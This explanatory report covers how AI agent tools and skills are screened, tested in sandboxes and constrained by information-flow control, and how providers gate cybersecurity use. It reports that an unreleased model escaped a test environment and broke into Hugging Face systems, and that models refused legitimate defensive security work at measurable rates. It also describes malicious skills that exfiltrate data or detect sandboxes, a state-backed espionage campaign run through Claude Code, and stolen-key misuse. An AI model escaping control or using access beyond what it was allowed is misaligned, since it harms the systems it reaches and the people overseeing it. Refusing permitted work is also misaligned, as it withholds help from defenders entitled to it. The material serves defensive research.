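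Mismatches can still make agents fail. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, with at least one in about two-thirds of them. This share is much higher than for MCP tools, partly because they also counted contradictions between documents and conflicts with the software a skill needs. They then tested three models on 49 tasks, each built around one real inconsistency. The models attempted the tasks with the original skill, with a corrected skill and with no skill.

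Correcting the skill raised the average task score by 0.136 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models read the skill in 97% of all runs, so the difference came from how they handled the mistake after reading it. Claude Haiku followed the mistake and failed the task in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek. Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies in a skill is a poor predictor of the risk of using it. They studied failed tasks, not attacks, and a model that recovers from a wrong version number might not notice a hidden upload.

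### What a semantic check cannot see

A check that reads only a skill's text can miss harmful code in its other files. SkillScreen caught 96.6% of a sample of 200 malicious skills in their original form, but 67.5% when the harmful commands were only in bundled code. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that reads the supporting files, which caught 99% of malicious packages with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. However, the training and test packages came from a single collection, and SkillScreen's results suggest that performance is worse on unfamiliar skills.

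A plausible description can also pass screening. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specialised scanner of tool names and descriptions flagged none of the malicious test tools.

Checks that compare a description with code need the code, which the operator of a remote server may not share. When a server's source is unavailable, Cisco's scanner relies on pattern rules and on models that analyze the definition. DCIChecker has so far covered only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working public servers.

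Having the right code is still not always enough. The undecidability results described earlier apply, and Shi and colleagues also warn that a tool's behaviour may depend on circumstances that arise only when it runs. For example, a perfect comparison of definition and code would find no mismatch in the office agent's original `run_query`, even though its next call might delete records.

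## Behavioural checks: what a tool does when it runs

A trial call to `run_query` on a copy of the database can answer questions about the tool's behaviour that reading its code can't. Whatever its name and description, a harmful tool must have some harmful effect, such as a missing record or a message to an outside address. Defenders can test for such effects before anyone relies on the tool, or block them in live use.

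### Testing in a sandbox

The office agent's owners could check `record_tool_5`, the renamed deletion tool, by filling a copy of the database with 100 invented customers, calling the tool with three record IDs, and comparing the database before and after. Three missing records would show that the tool deletes data. To look for leaks, they could plant a fake password file in the sandbox and log every file the tool opens, every program it starts and every address it contacts.

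Skills are harder to test, because written instructions do nothing until an agent follows them. SkillDetonate, which Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, describe, therefore runs an agent in the sandbox along with the skill:

1. The agent carries out the skill's instructions. If the skill writes new instructions for itself along the way, the agent follows those too.
2. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as a stored key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents.
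3. SkillDetonate follows the marker. If a program reads marked data, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked, so encrypting the data does not hide where it came from. The agent's model receives only the marker, so any text it writes that contains the marker must derive from the sensitive file.
4. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data goes to an address outside an allowlist. It also flags the skill for writing outside approved folders or running a program from an untrusted source.

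Ji and colleagues tested it on 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and two altered forms. It detected 96.7% of them and raised three false alarms in 150 runs on harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. It detected 87.3% of 622 malicious skills from public registries, also tested in three forms.

Static scanners lost much of their recall when a skill's form changed, while SkillDetonate's stayed fairly steady. But on the registry skills in their original form, Cisco's static scanner caught 98.6%, compared with SkillDetonate's 87.6%. Behavioural testing therefore adds most against skill authors who try to avoid detection.

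Tracking where data goes keeps false alarms low. When the researchers turned off this tracking and judged skills only by the sensitive operations they performed, detection hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills also read a stored key and use the network.

### SkillSentry's paired runs

An agent might open a file or delete a record even without the skill under test. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each task with and without the skill to check whether the skill caused the behaviour. The system first infers from the skill's description what the advertised task requires. It then searches the skill's files for anything that might go beyond those requirements, and designs a test for each suspicious behaviour. Every test has four runs, two of them with a decoy, such as a fake credential that the task doesn't need.

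| Environment | Run without the skill | Run with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | What the agent does anyway | What the skill adds |
| With a decoy | What the agent does when the decoy is present | What the skill adds when the decoy is present |

SkillSentry labels a skill unsafe only if a completed effect occurs with the skill but not without it, the effect can be traced to the skill's files, and the advertised task doesn't need it. Touching a decoy is not enough. If a test never reaches the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved".

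According to its files, one skill would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A language model that reviewed the skill's files accepted this claim. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder, gave no confirmation, and found that the skill deleted the decoys anyway.

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with checkers that only read skills. Skill Vetter, one of these, has a language model inspect the whole package.

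| Checker | SkillTrustBench: recall | SkillTrustBench: false positives | MalSkillBench: recall | MalSkillBench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| SkillSentry, tests only, without reading the files first | 8.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Skill Vetter, run on OpenClaw | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |

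On SkillTrustBench, running the skills reduced the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged from about half to one in 24. On MalSkillBench, running them had little advantage over Skill Vetter, which was several times faster.

In the row for tests alone, SkillSentry found almost nothing without the files as a guide to what to look for, because ordinary tasks rarely created the conditions in which a skill did harm. Reading a skill as well as running it works much better than only running it.

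### What a test can miss

A test reveals only behaviour that occurs during the test. Suppose a tool misbehaves at random in one call out of 1,000. The probability that n test calls all look normal is

0.999^n.

If a tool misbehaves at random on one call in 1,000, a test of 100 calls has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 3,000 calls to reduce that chance to 5%. Repeating the test doesn't help if the harm depends on a condition that the test never creates.

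SkillDetonate missed some harmful registry skills, mostly because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't act on it. A different model might have followed the instruction. Other missed skills needed an account or an outside server that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. A skill may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a sandbox. More realistic sandboxes reduce this problem, but Ji and colleagues say that no test environment is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour.

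Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. This is a particular problem with remote servers, because a client can't pin their code. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live MCP servers for flaws that outsiders could exploit and found 68 worth reporting. Registry entries and published source code could not have shown how these servers were configured in practice. But the results went out of date quickly, since 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed in one survey had disappeared three days later.

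Testing also takes time. SkillDetonate needs about 153 seconds per skill. SkillSentry averaged 119 seconds and nearly 190,000 input tokens per skill on a sample of 200. A registry can run these tests once for each new version, but a user who wants to install a skill immediately may not wait.

### Permissions and isolation

Live enforcement only has to block a forbidden action when a tool attempts it, so it doesn't need to predict what the tool will do. The read-only database account described earlier, for example, blocks a deletion whichever tool attempts it. An operating system can similarly isolate local tools by limiting each one to certain folders and network addresses.

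Such limits are fixed in advance, so they can't account for the data a tool sends. The office agent might have good reason to look up prices on a supplier's website, but not to include a customer's contract in the request. The owners can prevent that leak only by blocking the website, which also stops the agent from looking up prices.

Asking a person to approve each action is more flexible but unreliable. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. People also have to judge a command before it runs, when its effects may be hard to predict.

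### FIDES: labels that travel with data

Information-flow tracking addresses this problem by labelling data and checking the labels whenever the agent tries to act. It makes the source-and-sink analysis described earlier more precise because it follows the data in each run rather than only listing the paths data could take.

FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out, gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

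T combined with U = U

{Ana, Ben, Carla} combined with {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. FIDES has two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it.
- The agent may send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers.

If only Ana and Ben may read the salary file, a summary of it carries the same restriction. The software lets `send_message` deliver the summary to Ben but blocks it from sending the summary to an outside address, regardless of what prompted the model to try.

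Under simple labelling, an agent can't take any consequential action after the model reads an untrusted email, because everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires a summary, a separate language model with no tools writes one, and the summary goes into another variable.

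For some tasks, the agent needs information from the email, such as whether the sender wants a meeting. The separate model can return a single yes or no. The policy can let the agent act on this result because one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, run with and without the same kind of policy checks.

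| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The percentages are the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack. The policy checks stopped the attacks in both protected agents, and FIDES's variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. A stronger model recovered more, with FIDES completing 68% of the travel tasks when it used OpenAI's o1.

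The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Nobody could do that for attacks that haven't happened yet. FIDES also doesn't stop indirect leaks. Someone who can observe which tools an agent calls may infer something about the private data that influenced those calls.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the data arrives

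CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it uses two language models, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls it. If an employee asks the office agent to summarise a customer's letter for the account manager, the program might be:

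```python
letter = search_files("latest letter from Acme")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this letter", letter)
send_message(recipient="account manager", text=summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any software opens the letter. An instruction hidden in the letter can spoil the summary, but it can't add a fourth line that sends the letter elsewhere. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies policies written as ordinary Python functions. A policy might require that a message's recipient come from the employee's request, not from a document.

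The drawback is that CaMeL copes poorly with unexpected results. A program can include branches for different results, but only for those the privileged model anticipates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

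CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent treated it as trusted. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the average to 0.0%.

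Most of the 12.9% came from two older models. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, tailored to the model, have succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL may therefore be worth its drawbacks even for an owner with a strong model, because its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

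Both designs assume that the user is honest and the tools' descriptions are accurate, and they protect the user against hostile data. If `summarise_text` secretly keeps a copy of every document, labels help only if the owners already treat that tool as an outside recipient.

### Newer designs

Several systems from 2026 try to keep these guarantees at a lower cost, or extend them to more situations.

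*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) protects agents that remember things between requests. Such an agent might save a fraudulent invoice on Monday and be told to pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores labels with the saved data and checks the complete plan before any tool runs. Its label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside information in a consequential action, which an agent must do to pay a genuine invoice.

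*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons make flow control look worse than it is. The unprotected agent in these tests acts freely, but a careful owner would make it ask permission before every consequential action. Flow control can reduce those requests, since a person needs to approve only the actions that the policy doesn't already allow. The paper's agent, Prudentia, takes the policy into account when planning. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES. It can also ask a person to approve a source once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email instead of ten separate calls, though a mistake then affects all ten.

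Flowsh applies flow control to a shell, the most overloaded tool. It runs each command in a sandbox rather than trying to predict its effects, records which files the command reads, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows or asks the user about them. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall data once it has left the machine.

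Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded when Flowsh ran without human approval. Kim and colleagues used only 17 office-style tasks, so that comparison is less certain.

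All these systems depend on their policies. *APPA* (2026) describes tests of two FIDES set-ups on another benchmark, where between 5.0% and 30.8% of attacks succeeded in one condition. The policies in those set-ups left out several kinds of rule, such as limits on the exact recipient, so the result is little guide to how FIDES would perform with a better policy. But it does show that a finding of "zero successful attacks" depends on the policy and the set of attacks as well as the design.

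### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly built monitor can't enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or might have done instead.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. If a run of the program breaks a safety property, it does so at some definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. For the office agent, the monitor needs to remember only one fact:

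```python
if call.name == "send_message" and has_read_file:
    stop()
if call.name == "search_files":
    has_read_file = True
```

A monitor of this kind can't enforce the rule that the agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens. However long a ticket has been open, the agent could still close it at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "close every ticket within 24 hours", turns the rule into a safety property that the monitor can enforce, because the violation occurs when the time runs out.

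Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar ticket rule to motivate CaMeLoT, which checks CaMeL's program before it runs. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite set of states and searches every path for one that leaves a ticket open. Schneider's limit doesn't apply because CaMeLoT has the whole plan and can examine the different ways it could run. CaMeL's restricted form of Python makes this feasible, but the simplified treatment of loops can make CaMeLoT reject some safe plans.

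Schneider's monitors also can't enforce exact information-flow rules. Whether a message reveals a salary depends partly on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Better engineering therefore can't recover all the usefulness these systems lose.

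If two monitors watch the same agent, they enforce both policies, so adding a monitor never weakens the protection that another provides. Tools differ in this respect, because tools that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the monitor can observe and stop the actions it forbids. For example, "Never copy our documents" is a safety property, but an office can't enforce it on someone else's server.

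### Combining a name filter with a behavioural test

Because behavioural tests are slow, a registry might use a cheap filter to choose which tools to test. In the hypothetical registry of 10,000 tools from earlier, 100 are harmful, and the name filter flags 2,070, including 90 of the harmful ones. Suppose the registry tests only those 2,070, using a behavioural test with 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. If the two checks make their errors independently, the test flags

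90 × 0.97 ≈ 87 harmful tools and 1,980 × 0.02 ≈ 40 harmless ones.

About 69% of the final alarms are correct, compared with 4% for the name filter alone. The registry also tests only a fifth of its tools.

Now suppose developers of harmful tools learn about the filter and rename their tools, so that the filter flags only 10 of the 100. The behavioural test is as good as before, but it never runs on the other 90, so the combination catches 10 × 0.97, or about 10 harmful tools.

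| Arrangement | Harmful tools caught, of 100 | Harmless tools flagged | Testing time at 153 seconds per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter alone | 90 | 1,980 | None |
| Behavioural test on flagged tools | 87 | 40 | 88 hours |
| The same, after renaming | 10 | 40 | 85 hours |
| Behavioural test on every tool | 97 | 198 | 425 hours |

If the registry blocks only tools that fail both checks, the combined recall is the product of the two recalls, so it can't exceed the lower one. After renaming, the filter does worse than random selection. The 1,990 tools it selects for testing include 10 harmful ones, whereas 1,990 tools picked at random would include about 20.

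Assuming independent errors probably makes the estimate of false alarms too low. A tool with "delete" or "exec" in its name is more likely than most to do something drastic for a legitimate reason, so the behavioural test may wrongly flag more than 2% of the harmless tools that the filter selects. If it flagged 10% of them, there would be 198 false alarms instead of 40.

Passing a quick filter should therefore not exempt a tool from later checks. The registry could use the filter to decide which tools to test first, and still test the rest before listing them. The 425 hours are machine time, so 20 machines could finish in less than a day.

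If the registry can't test every tool, it can at least test a random sample of those that pass the filter. While the filter works, a sample of 1,000 would include about one harmful tool. After authors rename their harmful tools, a sample of that size would include about 11, so a rise in confirmed cases would be a sign that authors had learned to avoid the filter.

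## Legitimate tools used for illegitimate ends

Testing every tool in a registry could show exactly what each one does, but not whether a particular person should have it. Suppose the office's security team has its own agent with a tool called `scan_network`, which lists the computers on a network and the services they expose. The name is accurate, the description is complete, and a sandbox test would confirm both. The security team runs the tool to find forgotten machines that need updates, but an intruder would run it to find machines to break into.

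The case against judging such a tool by itself has five steps:

1. A defender and an intruder can run the same tool with the same kind of input.
2. The tool's name, definition, code and immediate effects are then the same for both.
3. The defender's use is acceptable because the network's owner authorised it and the defender means to protect the network. Neither is true of the intruder's use.
4. A check that examines only the tool therefore gives both people the same verdict.
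5. That verdict either helps the intruder or obstructs the defender.

Semantic overloading is not the cause, since `scan_network` does one well-defined thing. A more accurate definition wouldn't help either.

The target of a scan can help show whether the scan is authorised. The office knows which addresses it owns, so it can recognise a scan of someone else's. A model provider usually doesn't know which addresses a user owns, and many internal networks use the same private addresses, so the target often doesn't identify the owner.

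### When a ban for everyone makes sense

One reply is that some capabilities are dangerous enough to withhold from everybody, even though some defenders lose a useful tool. Let p be the share of requests that come from people who would do harm, H the average extra harm from helping one of them, and B the average benefit of helping anyone else. Blocking is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)B.

If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, refusing them all is justified only if the harm prevented by refusing an attacker's request is more than 999 times the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Extortion software could meet that condition, because almost nobody has a good use for it. A basic network scanner probably wouldn't, because free scanners have been available for decades and refusing to run one prevents little extra harm.

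Nobody can measure these quantities well, but providers make similar judgements. In mid-2026, Anthropic described four categories its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests to a model and its outputs) use for cybersecurity work on Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy people |
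| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, but it bans them because they have high potential for harm and often appear in real attacks. It also tries to block searches for software flaws only when other widely available models could not find the same flaws, so in effect it counts only the harm its own models would add.

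The reply works for the prohibited category but doesn't settle the question for high-risk dual-use activities, which include the daily work of many security professionals. Anthropic's test for those activities is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

### An espionage campaign with standard security tools

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which it connected to Claude through MCP servers.

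Anthropic lists the servers by function and does not reproduce their definitions. Accurate definitions could have shown the following.

| Kind of server | What a definition could have shown | A lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | The agent can operate a machine set up for security testing | A testing firm's ordinary work |
| Browser automation | The agent can explore websites | Testing the company's own site |
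| Code analysis | The agent can search code for flaws | Review before a release |
| Vulnerability testing | The agent can check whether a flaw is real | Confirming that a repair worked |
| Callback communication | The agent can receive a signal that a test succeeded | Confirming a suspected flaw |

Someone reading all five definitions could have told that the account did security testing, but not whose systems it tested. That might justify a closer look at the account, but hardly a ban. If 10,000 accounts had such a toolkit for lawful work and 20 had it for break-ins, a filter that recognised the toolkit perfectly would flag them all, and only 0.2% of the flagged accounts would be ones that had it for break-ins.

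The operators also lied about their authorisation, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this group with the other users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because it had automated the sequence from one technique to the next. Anthropic is now developing signals for such patterns, including "tool-augmented operations through MCP servers". This is close to screening by tool, but Guru and colleagues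 do not mention checking tools' names.

### Anthropic's verification tiers

Claiming authorisation is easy, so a provider can ask for evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that those models block prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests by default. Verified defenders can have the dual-use blocks relaxed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers the company introduced in October 2026.

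| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

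An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

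All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data to monitor for misuse, and people review the automated flags. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.

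These checks provide better evidence than a sentence in a prompt, but a person's identity and record don't establish their purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have also earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Such a person could have a real record of helping the companies they attack.

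Verification also depends on the verified customer being the one who uses the account. Some attackers in the same report used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. An attacker who stole a verified account would also face fewer restrictions. Anthropic requires Defense customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on December 15, 2026.

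### OpenAI's checks and access decisions

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated safeguards for models that the company rates High or Critical in cybersecurity capability. The safeguards monitor for "signals of potentially suspicious cybersecurity activity", and OpenAI may suspend access when the activity passes certain thresholds. The document does not specify the signals or the thresholds.

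Because thousands of people may reach OpenAI's models through one company's application, OpenAI lets the developer send a `safety_identifier`, a separate code for each user. If the developer does so, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers can appeal to regain access before the seven-day suspension ends. The identifier distinguishes between users' activity but doesn't show whether a user has permission to test a system.

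OpenAI handles permission through an application process called Daybreak, which has two tiers: Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced testing. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely when deciding on access. Its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses less only under Red, which is not open to individual applicants. Even approved customers must turn the setting on for a request.

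Whether a request succeeds can depend more on the sender's access than on the request's content. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test on requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

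Neither company's description of its safeguards lists tool names among the signals they use. A classifier that reads the model's whole input could use tool definitions, but neither company says whether its classifiers do.

### Blocked defensive work

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes a case in which safeguards hindered an emergency response. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The switch delayed its response.

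Bianco points out that Hugging Face hosts such models as its business and could switch quickly, whereas most organisations could not. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready. He also argues that attackers don't have this problem, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

One case doesn't show how often this happens. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The study counted vague answers as refusals too.

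| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so these rates are no guide to current products. The researchers also tested no malicious requests, so the study can't show how much harm the same refusals would have prevented.

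The models refused requests with suspicious words 2.7 times as often as requests without them, much as a word filter would. But a predictor that used only those words and statements of authorisation did little better than chance. It ranked a refused request above an accepted one 57% of the time, compared with 83% for a predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole request. Part of this gap is expected because the published rates imply that only about a tenth of the requests contained either feature. Still, the models seem to have responded to the topic of the requests, and defenders studying an attack have to raise the same topic as attackers.

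Telling the model that a request was authorised appears to have made it more likely to refuse. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. Some suspicion is reasonable, since the espionage group made a false claim of this kind, but it also leads to more refusals for honest users who explain that they are authorised.

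Figures for current safeguards are scarcer. OpenAI expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that could still include a large share of security work. If 1% of requests concerned security and the checks blocked a fifth of those, they would affect only 0.2% of traffic. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by users outside its verification programme, although it had earlier listed the reverse engineering of malware as benign. The safeguards may also block permitted work by verified users.

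### Why providers accept false positives

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and that users can sometimes trick them. The company therefore sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. This "safety margin" raises recall but also produces more false positives. It also means someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only low-risk material.

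Fable 5 had a much larger margin than earlier models. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users, but accepted it so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. If it had been unable to restrict the cyber capabilities, it might have kept the whole model from the public. Users could still get help with some blocked requests, because Anthropic notified them and sent the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

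Some evidence suggests that the restrictions matter to attackers. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Fable or the company's Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards but a restricted release. This is weak evidence, because Fable 5 came out only in June and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Stronger evidence comes from a criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. The group would have had little reason to try if unrestricted models had fully met its needs.

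Both companies also want defenders to have a head start. OpenAI argues that attackers will increasingly use AI, so trusted defenders should get the strongest models before attacks grow in scale. It accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, so it controls access to them.

A provider can also give defenders the results of a powerful model without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 on a fixed task and return only a specific output, such as a suggested repair. The user can't ask the model to write an attack, so Anthropic considers the risk much lower. This approach suits routine repairs better than an emergency like Hugging Face's, in which investigators don't know what they will need to ask.

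### Checking a call against the approved scope

A provider's approval to use a model does not authorise any particular scan. OpenAI says its trusted access programme does not configure a customer's tools or set the limits of a test. OpenAI tells developers to compare each sensitive tool call with the approved scope, refuse unauthorised actions, and ask a person about ambiguous or high-risk ones. The application should also refuse the call if the review system is unavailable.

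For the office's security agent, the basic check could be short:

```python
if call.name == "scan_network" and call.args["target"] not in approved_targets:
    return "This target is outside the approved test."
```

The permission comes from `approved_targets`, which someone with authority over the network must keep current. A dishonest member of the security team could still scan an approved machine and sell the results. An intruder who builds their own agent can leave out the check.
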